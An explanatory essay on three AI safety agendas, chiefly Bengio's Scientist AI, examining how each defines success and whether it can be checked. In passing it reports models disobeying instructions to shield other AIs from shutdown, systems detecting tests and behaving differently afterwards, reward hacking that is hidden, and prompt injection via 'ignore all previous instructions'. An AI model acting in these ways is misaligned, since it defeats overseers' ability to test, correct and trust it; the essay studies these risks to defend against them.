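# How Scientist AI, Cognitive Emulation and Safeguarded AI Define Success, and Whether It Can Be Checked

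## What counts as an end state, and what makes one checkable

Scientist AI, cognitive emulation and Safeguarded AI are three research agendas in AI safety. All three started from a worry about where general-purpose AI is heading, especially about agents, which are systems that plan and act on their own across most of the tasks people do. Developers mostly respond by training such agents more carefully and testing them before release. Researchers behind the three agendas set out to build a different kind of system, whose safety would follow from how it works.

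To judge a proposal like that, we need to know what would count as success. Each agenda has an end state, the situation in which its proponents would regard their safety problem as solved. It also needs a success criterion, the stated property that a system or the world must have for the end state to be reached. A criterion is checkable if some test, proof or observation could show that the property holds, or that it fails. "This banking app is secure" is not checkable because it doesn't specify what would count against it. A checkable version would be "This banking app never sends more than £100 without a password."

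### The three agendas

Scientist AI is the project of Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher in Montreal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) set out the plan in February 2025, and in June Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to carry it out. LawZero had a staff of 15 researchers and nearly $30 million in funding, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). It wants to train a system to explain what it observes and assign probabilities to statements, whereas the large companies train agents to pursue goals. Scientists could use the system for research, developers to check the actions that other AI agents propose, and AI researchers to build smarter systems more safely. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio adds the later aim of finding out whether safe agents could be built on the same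 foundation.

Cognitive emulation comes from Conjecture, a London start-up that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced in April 2022. Its post *Cognitive Emulation* (25 February 2023) gives the goal as "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system with human-level ability in all areas, and an aligned one would want what its makers intend. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) describes systems assembled from many narrow components that follow human reasoning steps in readable form, with a person in the loop. Conjecture presented this as a step towards a full solution to alignment. The copy of *Cognitive Emulation* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, says Conjecture would share few technical details for the time being because most other developers were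 racing to build the most powerful AI they could.

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027. David "davidad" Dalrymple launched it, and Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. The first plan was to use general-purpose AI to build specialised systems for high-risk settings, and to persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified gatekeeper, a system that the AI's actions must pass through before they take effect. Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, replaces that plan. The programme now builds open-source tools that fleets of AI agents can use to write software, hardware designs and control systems, and to prove properties of what they produce. Unlike the other two agendas,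 it now uses agents to do the work, and it relies on the proofs so that people don't have to trust the agents blindly.

### Agents, and systems that only answer

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues define agents as things that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. Agency comes in degrees, and LawZero lists three pillars of it on its research page: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to the system). A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but have no affordances. LawZero's design pursues intelligence and limits the other two.

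A non-agentic system answers questions without choosing its answers to bring about outcomes. Suppose someone asks two friends whether it will rain. One gives her best estimate, while the other wants company indoors and gives whatever figure will keep the asker at home. Both might reply "70 per cent", so a single answer does not reveal how it was produced. This is a large part of why non-agency is hard to check. A system can also know about manipulation without being manipulative, just as, in Bengio's comparison, a psychologist can study a sociopath without acting like one.

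Researchers disagree about what an agent is, as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes before adopting a definition that includes "limited external control". *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) includes persistence in the concept, meaning that an agentic system accumulates state and experience over time. The choice of definition affects what has to be checked. An engineer can confirm from the code that a program keeps nothing between one question and the next, which is enough to show that it is not an agent if agency requires persistence. But if agency means choosing answers for their effects, the missing memory makes some strategies harder without settling whether the program chooses answers that way.

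Whether a system acts as an agent also depends on how people use it. Bengio and colleagues concede that a bad actor could turn a non-agentic AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach some goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. This loop would pursue the goal even if every answer were an honest prediction.

### Priors, posteriors and honest mistakes

Scientist AI's criterion depends on the Bayesian posterior. This is the result of updating a prior, or set of starting probabilities, to account for the data.

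Suppose Anna sees that her neighbour's car is gone and wonders whether he is on holiday. Beforehand, she would have put the chance at 10 per cent. The car is gone nine times in ten when he is on holiday and three times in ten when he isn't, because he runs errands. The probability that he is on holiday and the car is gone is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the probability that he isn't and the car is gone is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Her posterior probability that he is on holiday is therefore 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27), or 25 per cent. Ben sees the same empty drive but started from 50 per cent, so the same calculation gives him 75 per cent. Both reasoned correctly, though the neighbour may not be on holiday.

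Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use "honest" in this limited sense in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the later, more formal account of the design. They mean that a system's answers follow from the prior, the model class and the data, regardless of what those answers will cause. They accept that the posterior can be wrong when the data are thin or the prior is bad. Anna had only two possibilities to weigh, but a system that answers open-ended questions faces far too many to add up exactly, so a trained network only approximates the posterior. How closely it does so depends on the computation spent. Whether the network matches the posterior is therefore a separate question from whether the posterior matches the world, and a good answer to the first is no evidence about the second.

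### Proofs, and what they are proofs about

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a property in every case the proof covers, whereas testing checks only some cases. For example, an app might split a restaurant bill of T pence among n diners by charging everyone q, the whole-number part of T/n, and adding the remainder r to the first diner's share. A tester might try a thousand bills, but a one-line proof covers every bill and any number of diners. Since r is defined as T − nq, the payments add up to nq + r = T.

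Real systems need much longer proofs, and most of the effort goes into finding them. Large-scale verification by AI is conceivable because a proof certificate, the mathematical object that establishes the property, can be far easier to check than to find, much as anyone can check a completed sudoku. Ammann's programme relies on this difference by having an untrusted AI search for proofs and a small trusted program check them.

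It is easy to argue against relying on tests alone for current AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. The paper proposes that a safety guarantee should have a world model (a mathematical description of how the system and its surroundings behave), a safety specification (a formal statement of which behaviour is acceptable) and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification.

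The verifier's proof applies only to the world model, which may be wrong. A satnav route can be provably the shortest on the map and still lead to a closed road. Dalrymple and colleagues quantify this risk in a simple case. If a policy provably meets its specification over n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then one should believe that the policy meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand, even though the proof is the same. The proof does not supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it by observing the world.

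Critics of the approach say the world may be too complex to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, but stating an assumption doesn't make it true. Measuring a model's error may help. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research in which agents learn world models with a measurable abstraction error, which is roughly how much accuracy the model loses by simplifying. But a measurement reflects the conditions under which it was taken, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves advise assuming that conditions will shift, partly because powerful AI will change them.

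Scientist AI has the same gap in another form. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues state their safety result relative to the posterior. They write that their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough for the posterior to identify the relevant hazards.

### A system, a training process, a state of the world

Discussions of these agendas often mix three kinds of claim. "There is no glass in this loaf" is about a product. "This bakery sieves all its flour" is about the process that makes it. "Nobody in town fell ill from bread this year" is about the world. To check them, one would cut up the loaf, inspect the bakery and read the hospital records. The claims are also fairly independent, since a careful bakery can still produce a bad loaf, and people in town can fall ill from another bakery's bread.

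The 2026 Scientist AI paper explicitly separates the first two. Its central property, consequence-invariance, roughly means indifference to which futures a prediction brings about. Bengio and colleagues define it separately for a predictor and for a training process, but they require it only of the training process, because a half-trained predictor makes lopsided errors and will almost certainly lack the property. Their main theorem therefore bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, which doesn't establish whether the particular predictor someone deploys is safe.

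Cognitive emulation's criterion is mainly about the product. People should be able to say in advance what the system will be unable to do. Safeguarded AI began with a criterion of the third sort as well, an international consensus that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers. Ammann now judges such a consensus less likely to come in time, and the programme has turned to making society more resilient. The difficulty was that this part of the end state depended on other people's decisions, not that a theorem had failed.

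### Five questions for any criterion

The load rating on a bridge sign, such as "20 tonnes", is a good model for a success criterion because most people know what it is for and roughly how engineers arrive at it.

1. What exactly would someone measure or prove? That the structure carries a 20-tonne vehicle with a stated margin. "The bridge is safe" would be a different and much vaguer claim.
2. Could anyone show failure? Yes. Drive a 20-tonne lorry across and look for cracks.
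3. Could anyone show success before deployment? Largely. Engineers can calculate the stresses from the drawings and the strength of the steel, then park loaded lorries on the bridge before it opens.
4. Who does the checking, and who can change the criterion? Ideally an inspector whom the builder does not pay. The owner, though, may be able to repaint the sign to read 30.
5. What must one assume outside the check? That the steel matches the drawings, that the river leaves the foundations alone, and that drivers obey the sign.

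The second and third questions have very different answers for AI. A single bad case refutes a claim of safety, but a long search that finds none proves little without a theory of why there should be none. Bridge builders once had the same problem. According to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Bengio and colleagues say that experiments could refute a key assumption behind the 2026 bound on dangerous predictors but could not certify it on their own. AI also poses a problem that bridge inspectors never had, because an AI system may detect features of a test and behave differently once the test is over.

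On the fourth question, it helps to look at how much the designer decides. In the 2026 paper the designer names the harmful event and sets the threshold of added risk above which a predictor counts as dangerous. Raise the threshold and fewer predictors are dangerous by definition, with no change in any of them. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have societies settle such limits by collective deliberation. Checking also has to convince people other than the developer. Ammann notes that a proof is worth only as much as the set of parties willing to act on it, and that an outsider needs good reason to believe it concerns the system on offer and not some other one. (An impeccable load calculation for the next bridge downstream is no use to anybody.)

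On the fifth question, a long list of assumptions does not count against a criterion. An agenda that states no assumptions probably has just as many, and stating them gives critics something specific to challenge. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the release about the 2026 paper, calls the result a formal case resting on assumptions and disclaims any absolute guarantee.

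### Why a checkable criterion may not be enough

Bengio and colleagues' guardrail withholds an answer when the predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk. Many answers could each pass this check and still add up to a large effect, so Bengio and colleagues also need a condition on the whole run of answers, which a developer must check or assume separately.

Some systems pass a check only because they do nothing useful. In the 2026 paper, a predictor that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly consequence-invariant. A system that withholds every answer also adds no harm, because the paper uses withholding every answer as the baseline for measuring added harm. People who wanted answers would presumably get them from some other, less careful system.

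The criterion also leaves some risks out. The 2026 safety argument explicitly excludes deliberate misuse, honest errors and the behaviour of larger agents built around the predictor. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more broadly that solving the technical problem is not enough if the solution is not implemented globally. A proof about one developer's system does not constrain another developer who never adopted it.

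A criterion nearer to what people care about, such as "no AI system causes a catastrophe", might narrow these gaps, but nobody can confirm in advance that it will be met, and anyone who saw it fail would find out too late. The criteria that are easiest to check tend to concern small, well-described things, so a further argument has to show that meeting them leads to safety. The choice of harmful event shows how much that argument may have to establish. Bengio and colleagues remark that specifying harm well enough to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They argue that their design can tolerate an imperfect specification, because only the guardrail and the analysis use it and training never rewards the predictor for satisfying it. That removes one incentive to exploit the wording, but a harm that the wording misses would still get past the guardrail,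 and the theorem would not cover it.

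## Scientist AI: a predictor trained to have no goals

Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, incubated LawZero before its launch in June 2025. According to LawZero (2025), its early donors included the Future of Life Institute, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that the Gates Foundation was also a backer by January 2026. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues thank ARIA, the agency behind Safeguarded AI, among other supporters.

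Bengio's aim at launch was to "demonstrate the methodology" so that donors, governments or AI companies would pay to train the system at the scale of the largest existing ones, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He thought it would need that scale because a system that checks an AI agent should be at least as smart as the agent.

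A non-technical overview followed in early 2026 and the formal paper in July. In 2025 LawZero intended to use open-source AI models to train its system, according to TRT World. But in the formal paper, Bengio and colleagues no longer plan to start the Predictor from an existing language model, because their guarantees require it to learn only from specially prepared data. They would still accept an adapted language model as an experiment, to see whether the method improves safety and reasoning. A team that cannot reuse an existing model has to pay for all of the training itself.

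### Which parts of agency the design limits

Of the three pillars of agency, the design limits affordances and goal-directedness, according to LawZero's *Research* page. Neither disappears completely.

Affordances are the easier pillar to limit. The Predictor takes a statement and returns a number between 0 and 1. It keeps no memory from one question to the next, and it cannot search the web or run a program. Ordinary code around it, called the Scaffold, does those things, and engineers can read that code. The Predictor still has one affordance because people act on its numbers, so a forecast that a bank will fail can cause the bank to fail.

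Goal-directedness is harder, because nobody writes a language model's goals into its code. Bengio discussed where they come from in an interview with Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded on 16 April 2026. Developers first train a model to continue text written by people, who had goals such as staying alive. Then they reward the model for giving answers that people like and for completing tasks. Wiblin was surprised that Bengio worried so much about the first stage, when companies openly train agents to pursue goals afterwards. Bengio replied that models had disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from being shut down. He could not see how this would help a model get rewards, but said that protecting others like oneself is very human. The example is suggestive at best, since a model can also learn odd habits from its rewards.

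Scientist AI uses contextualization, a way of preparing the data, to deal with goals that come from imitation, and consequence-invariant training to deal with goals that come from reward.

### A claim about ginger, from website to answer

Take a company that sells ginger tablets and writes on its website that ginger prevents migraines. (The claim and the figures about it are invented.)

The first step, contextualization, turns every source into two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that somebody said something, along with the source, venue and date. The company's claim becomes "Company G's website stated in March 2025 that ginger prevents migraines". This record is true even if the tablets don't prevent migraines. If researchers ran a trial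 and counted the patients' migraines, the counts would be factual observations.

Training then teaches the Predictor to assign probabilities that fit all these records. A doctor can put "Ginger prevents migraines" in the factual form and ask for the probability that it is true. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an ordinary language model, by contrast, only answers questions about what a person would say.

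How much a claim should change the answer depends on who made it. Suppose the claim has a 10 per cent probability of being true before anyone looks at the website. A company that sells ginger would probably print it whether or not it was true, so seeing it on the company's site leaves the probability at about 10 per cent. A society of neurologists might endorse the claim half the time if it was true and one time in twenty if it was false. Its endorsement would raise the probability to (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 53 per cent. Bengio similarly argues that even a large number of people saying the Earth is flat need not make it more likely, if the best explanation is that they belong to a group with false beliefs.

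Such explanations come from the Explainer, a trained component that the paper places in the prediction stage. It proposes statements nobody has observed, such as "Company G earns more when people believe in ginger", and the Predictor assigns each one a probability. Whenever someone makes a claim, Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to include the claim's truth as one possible reason the person made it. The Predictor must therefore assign a probability to the claim that ginger works, even if no one has ever run a trial.

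The Explainer can also help with the doctor's question. Suppose a trial favoured ginger, and the Explainer proposes "The patients could taste which tablets contained ginger", which would spoil the comparison. The Predictor gives this statement a 60 per cent chance of being true. It gives ginger a 20 per cent chance of working if the patients could taste it, and 70 per cent if they couldn't. The answer is the weighted average, 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40. With many such statements there would be too many combinations to add up, so the system samples some of them and averages the results. The system can give the doctor the statement about taste along with the 40 per cent, and the doctor can then check whether the tablets tasted of ginger.

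Before the answer goes out, it has to pass the Guardrail. This is the Predictor again, now estimating the probability of a harm H that the designers have named, once on the assumption that the answer goes out and once on the assumption that it doesn't. The added risk is

logit Q(H | answer released) − logit Q(H | answer withheld),

where Q is the Predictor's probability and logit p means ln(p / (1 − p)). A negative result counts as zero. If the added risk reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the answer.

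For the ginger question, H might be that a patient comes to serious harm after giving up an effective treatment. If the probability of H is 1.0 per cent without the answer and 1.1 per cent with it, the added risk is about 0.10. That is below an α of 0.5, so the doctor gets the answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a question that fails the check, in which a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor's estimate is 55 per cent, but releasing that number has a 30 per cent chance of causing a harm on the designers' list, so the user gets a symbol meaning "no prediction". If the harm would otherwise have had a 1 per cent chance, the added risk would be about 3.7.

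The formula responds to proportional changes in the odds of harm. A rise in probability from one in a thousand to one in a hundred adds 2.3, but a rise from 40 to 50 per cent adds only 0.4. With α at 0.5, the Guardrail would block an answer that caused the first rise and release one that caused the second, even though the second means harm in another tenth of cases. This may suit catastrophes, but designers worried about everyday medical harms would need a lower threshold for those. The comparison also treats silence as the cautious choice, which it may not be for someone asking whether their chest pain needs an ambulance. Bengio and colleagues say that such settings need a separate analysis.

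### Whether the factual form means "true"

Contextualization can mislabel records. If it labels a sound measurement as somebody's claim (a communication act), the measurement still counts as evidence, though weaker. But if it labels a false statement as a fact, the Predictor has to treat the statement as true, because the posterior is conditioned on the records. Bengio and colleagues therefore label records as communication acts by default, and they recommend data checks and more abstention to handle the remaining errors.

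Scientist AI's designers have set requirements for an algorithm that sorts facts from communication acts, but they have not supplied one, and the boundary is not entirely clear. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its examples of factual statements. But researchers infer this from many studies rather than measuring it directly, and the 2026 paper treats the scientific theories that people communicate as communication acts. The two accounts may be compatible, since the factual form can also express a hypothesis whose truth is unknown. If LawZero does mean to store well-established conclusions as facts, the smoking example is harmless, but the same rule would once have admitted the mistaken view that stress causes most stomach ulcers.

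A harder problem is what the factual form refers to. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that on most topics of interest, the data contain only what people have said. If the Predictor never sees a measurement of what makes marriages last, training might produce a Predictor for which "X is true" means roughly "therapists would agree that X", and this reading could account for everything therapists have written. Bengio and colleagues reply that a factual statement has to fit all its paraphrases, translations, contradictions and related measurements, and that a distorted reading would need a longer description to do so. They present this as an assumption that experiments should test. I find the argument fairly convincing for ginger, where trials could exist, but weaker for marriages, because the consensus of therapists may well be the simplest pattern in the data. A user could not easily tell whether the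 Predictor was reporting that consensus or the truth.

Even with contextualization, the Predictor could still model bad behaviour. Someone could ask it which words would come next in a con artist's letter, and Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor would answer as well as a language model. The hope is that it would describe con artists only when someone asks about them, and not write like one when someone asks about ginger. The same separation might help against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command such as "ignore all previous instructions" in a text, because the Predictor would treat the command only as a fact about what somebody wrote. LawZero says the question needs more study, and an attacker might also target the sorting process.

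### What the training may not reward

Accuracy alone does not stop a system from steering the world. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who wants to predict how his team will do at the World Cup. He can predict a defeat and then lose on purpose.

Consequence-invariant training removes the incentive to do this. Bengio and colleagues require that the training objective, the updates and the choice between saved versions never reward, penalise or select a Predictor for the effects of its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired.

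The rule excludes the usual way of making a chatbot, in which the AI generates thousands of responses and receives feedback on each, as TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* describes. It also forbids developers from keeping whichever version made the most accurate forecasts after release, since this would favour a version that made its own forecasts come true. Even rewarding good effects breaks the rule. If a medical Predictor got credit whenever a patient recovered, training would favour overstating a treatment's chances of success so that patients kept taking it.

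The Predictor can still predict consequences, because its training score does not depend on which consequences occur. Someone can ask it, for example, how many patients would stop taking their tablets after hearing "40 per cent". Training scores the answer by how closely it matches the posterior, and would give no credit for keeping patients on their tablets.

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. To handle this, the Predictor learns to treat the release of an answer as an outside intervention, which can affect the future but not the past. The Scaffold searches for a forecast that stays correct once people have heard it. Suppose a hospital publishes the probability p that its emergency department will be full tonight, and a higher p keeps more people away, so that the actual probability is 0.9 − 0.5p. The only consistent forecast is 0.6, because 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

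In other cases there are several consistent forecasts. A warning that flour will run out makes people stock up, so either a high or a low forecast of a shortage might come true, and whoever picks the forecast decides whether there is a shortage. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the Scaffold. It still steers the outcome, but it must follow explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the answer with less predicted harm.

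The paper also defines consequence-invariance mathematically. Let σ be any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior, for example by swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁).

The right side of the equation is the probability that a training step turns the Predictor Qₜ₋₁ into Qₜ. The left side is the same probability after relabelling the questions that both Predictors answer. The two sides would differ if training were more likely to push the Predictor towards causing heads than towards causing tails.

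A toy example in the paper applies the same symmetry to a Predictor. A counter moves along a number line one step at a time, and the chance that it steps right is whatever the Predictor forecasts, within limits of 25 and 75 per cent. Any forecast in that range is correct, so a Predictor could steer the counter without losing accuracy. If left and right must mirror each other, a push to the right at −3 must come with an equal push to the left at +3. The Predictor then cannot hold the counter at +5, which would take a push to the right at both points, but it can still hold it at 0, which takes a push to the right at −3 and to the left at +3. The protection therefore covers only targets that some symmetry maps to a different target. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat and do not analyse how many such symmetries real questions have.

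An auditor could check much of the plain rule by searching the training code for rewards tied to outcomes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical version is difficult to certify from a system's behaviour, but they think it should be possible to write an objective that has the property by definition. For example, they suggest learning beliefs about the past from the data, deriving predictions about the future from those beliefs, and preventing errors in the predictions from altering the beliefs. They have not yet analysed whether this method satisfies the equation.

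Feedback can also pass through developers' decisions. The effects of earlier answers may enter the data for a later training run as ordinary records, but they must not influence which future Predictors developers select. Read strictly, this rule forbids developers to withdraw a Predictor that caused trouble and train another, which any responsible company would do. One withdrawal would be unlikely to produce a manipulative Predictor, but a long series would favour Predictors whose harm went unnoticed. An audit of the code would miss this effect because developers make these decisions outside the code.

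### What counts as success, and the evidence so far

LawZero wants the Predictor to be accurate and safe. In the 2026 paper, an accurate Predictor gives answers that approach the posterior, allows for the intended reading of a question, and is rarely confident when the posterior is not. What counts as confident depends on a tolerance ρ. With ρ at 0.1, the Predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability above 95 per cent when the posterior is below 90 per cent, or below 5 per cent when the posterior is above 10 per cent. Such failures should become vanishingly rare as training continues. The Predictor is safe enough if, behind its Guardrail, it adds no more than a chosen amount of risk over a whole deployment. Bengio and colleagues prove results about accuracy and safety, under assumptions that need examining separately.

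Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for a question about ginger, so many of the proposed tests check for inconsistencies instead. A tester would rephrase or translate a question, compare the factual form with the "someone said" form, and check that contradictory statements don't both get high probabilities. A Predictor that answered 40 per cent in English and 70 per cent in French would fail, but it could pass by giving the same wrong answer in both languages.

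As of late 2026, LawZero does not appear to have published results from a Scientist AI prototype, or from any of these tests on a trained Predictor. It does list an experiment on existing models. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues took Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and either blanked out part of their internal activity at one sentence or added random noise to it. They then asked the models multiple-choice questions, such as which sentence had been disturbed. All the models could locate the disturbance easily, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to tell blanking from noise. Developers have used similar blanking in training, so a model might conceivably detect it and infer that it is being trained. That would be a reason to distrust behavioural tests of today's models, but the experiment isn't evidence that Scientist AI works.

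Experiments on the real design may follow. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. According to Wiblin, critics of the proposal argue that Scientist AI may come too late to matter because leading AI systems are improving so fast and cost so much to match.

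In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio said that LawZero had since shifted to shorter-term goals that could have an impact sooner. It now wants to show that AI can be trained in a way that does not almost systematically lead to reward hacking, in which a system cheats and tries to hide it instead of doing what people asked. Reward hacking is much easier to measure than closeness to a posterior. Researchers could train two systems on the same tasks, one with the new method and one without, and count how often each cheats, though they would miss any cheating that nobody detected. Reward hacking is also a fault of systems that are rewarded for completing tasks. The Predictor never gets such rewards, so a good result would not show whether anyone can build it.

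## Scientist AI's convergence guarantee and what it leaves open at finite compute

The case for trusting a Scientist AI rests on Bengio's argument that, with enough data and computation, the system will almost never be confident in a claim unless that claim also has high probability under the Bayesian posterior. But developers have to decide whether to trust networks trained with limited data and computation. The finite-compute gap is the difference between what researchers can prove about the ideal posterior and what holds for such a network. An earlier paper from the same research programme sets this gap aside by assuming that the posterior is already available.

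### Guarding against a theory that might be true

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, asked how to limit the risk of an action when nobody knows which theory of the world is right. Suppose a restaurant's AI system wants to serve a basket of wild mushrooms, and three theories fit the photographs. (The figures are invented.)

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that a guest falls seriously ill, if the theory is true |
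|---|---|---|
| Harmless species | 90% | 0.1% |
| Species that some people cannot tolerate | 8% | 2% |
| Poisonous lookalike | 2% | 30% |

The average risk, weighted by the posterior, is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.08 × 2 + 0.02 × 30 = 0.85 per cent. If the restaurant blocks anything at 1 per cent or more, it will serve the mushrooms. But the true risk can be higher than the average, and it is 30 per cent if these are the lookalikes. If the restaurant instead used the highest risk given by any conceivable theory, it would never serve anything.

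The 2024 paper takes a middle course. The system multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the harm that theory predicts, then uses the harm predicted by the theory with the largest product. The products here are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.60 per cent. The lookalike theory has the largest, so it is the cautious hypothesis, and the system acts as if the risk were 30 per cent and throws the mushrooms away.

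Once the true theory has the highest posterior probability, another theory can match or beat its product of posterior probability and predicted harm only by predicting more harm. The cautious hypothesis is the theory with the highest product, so it predicts at least as much harm as the true theory does.

The true theory is certain to become and remain the most probable one if the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source. It must also be among the theories considered, with a prior probability above zero, and the theories must make different predictions. The theorem does not give the number of observations this takes, though Bengio and colleagues note that stronger assumptions would give a rate of convergence.

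Without the condition on the prior, the posterior may never converge. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly, but the system's prior includes only two theories, that heads comes up 60 per cent of the time or 40 per cent. The posterior will keep swinging for ever between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

The condition on the observations usually fails for an AI agent, because its own choices affect what it sees next. The 2024 paper has a weaker result for this case. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. For example, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that it ever drops below a twentieth of its prior.

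The system can then keep every theory that passes a plausibility cut-off and use the highest risk of harm that any of them predicts. A theory passes if its probability is at least a chosen fraction of the combined probability of itself and all the likelier theories. A 5 per cent cut-off excludes the lookalike theory and gives an estimated risk of 2 per cent, while a 1 per cent cut-off keeps it and gives an estimate of 30 per cent.

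If the cut-off is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never lower than the true risk, for any action at any time. But nobody knows the true theory's prior, because nobody knows which theory is true. If that prior were one in a million, a developer who wanted 95 per cent confidence would need a cut-off below one in 20 million, which almost any alarming theory could pass.

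### An experiment with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tried these rules on a bandit problem, a standard test in which an agent chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each of the ten machines had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determined which features paid. The agent started by assigning equal probability to all 1,024 possible lists and updated those probabilities after each noisy payout. If a payout exceeded a fixed limit, the machine exploded and the game ended, so the most profitable machines were also the most dangerous. A game lasted at most 25 turns, and the results cover 10,000 games.

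A guardrail blocked any machine whose estimated chance of exploding was above a threshold. One version used the true list, which a real guardrail would not have. The others used the posterior average, the cautious hypothesis, or the set of theories above a cut-off.

Even the cheating guardrail lost many games when the threshold was 10 per cent. That is unsurprising, since 25 turns at a 10 per cent risk each give a 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93 per cent chance of an explosion. The guardrail rejected almost every machine when the cut-off was near zero, which left few explosions and little reward, but it rejected few machines when the cut-off was near one, and explosions were common. At cut-offs between these extremes, it did about as well as the plain average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The cautious hypothesis was about as restrictive as a very low cut-off.

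The theorem held, but the experiment did not find a setting clearly better than averaging. For 95 per cent confidence with 1,024 equally likely lists, the theorem needs a cut-off below about one in 20,000, which is towards the end of the range where the guardrail blocked nearly everything. High cut-offs had a worse problem, usually leading to an underestimate when a machine's true chance of exploding was 50 per cent.

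The experiment also avoided the finite-compute gap, because a computer can update 1,024 probabilities exactly. A system that answers open-ended questions cannot update its probabilities exactly. Bengio and colleagues list estimating the posterior efficiently, finding a cautious hypothesis and dealing with a trained network's errors as open problems.

### What more data changes and what more compute changes

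In the 2026 paper, a trained Predictor takes the place of the exact posterior, which adds a second source of error.

Suppose a half-trained Predictor estimates the risk from the mushrooms at 0.5 per cent, when the posterior is 0.85 per cent. More training can bring the estimate up to 0.85 per cent, but no amount of computation on the photographs can improve on that. The restaurant would need more evidence, such as a spore print, the coloured pattern that a mushroom cap leaves on paper overnight. Suppose the poisonous lookalike leaves a white print nine times in ten, and each of the other species one time in twenty. If the print is white, the probability of the lookalike rises from 2 to 27 per cent, and the average risk rises to 8.2 per cent.

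Bengio and colleagues keep the data fixed during a training run. They write Pₙ for the posterior after n records and Qₜ for the Predictor after t steps of training. More compute should move Qₜ towards Pₙ. Adding records changes Pₙ, so the Predictor then needs more training to approach the new posterior. Some questions, such as what somebody privately intended, would remain uncertain even with unlimited records.

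In September 2026, LawZero secured 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, partly for computing infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The added compute should allow the Predictor to get closer to its posterior, but nobody can yet calculate how close a given computing budget would get it.

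### The assumption behind the proof

The 2026 paper calls this protection against overconfidence "epistemic caution". Proposition 4.14 states that the share of questions on which the Predictor is overconfident goes to zero as training continues.

The proof is short. With a tolerance of 0.1, any overconfident answer is more than 5 percentage points from the posterior. For example, the answer might be above 95 per cent when the posterior is below 90. So if the gap eventually falls below 5 points on almost all questions, almost none of the answers can be overconfident.

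The "if" is Assumption 4.13. It states that there is an error δₜ, shrinking to zero as training continues, such that

λₙ(questions where |Qₜ − Pₙ| > δₜ) → 0,

where λₙ measures how likely each question is to come up after release. In other words, Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor converges to the posterior and deduce that its confident errors become rare. The deduction is correct, but it contains nothing about whether neural networks converge. Someone who doubted that a real Predictor would get close to the posterior would have no reason to change their mind after reading the proof.

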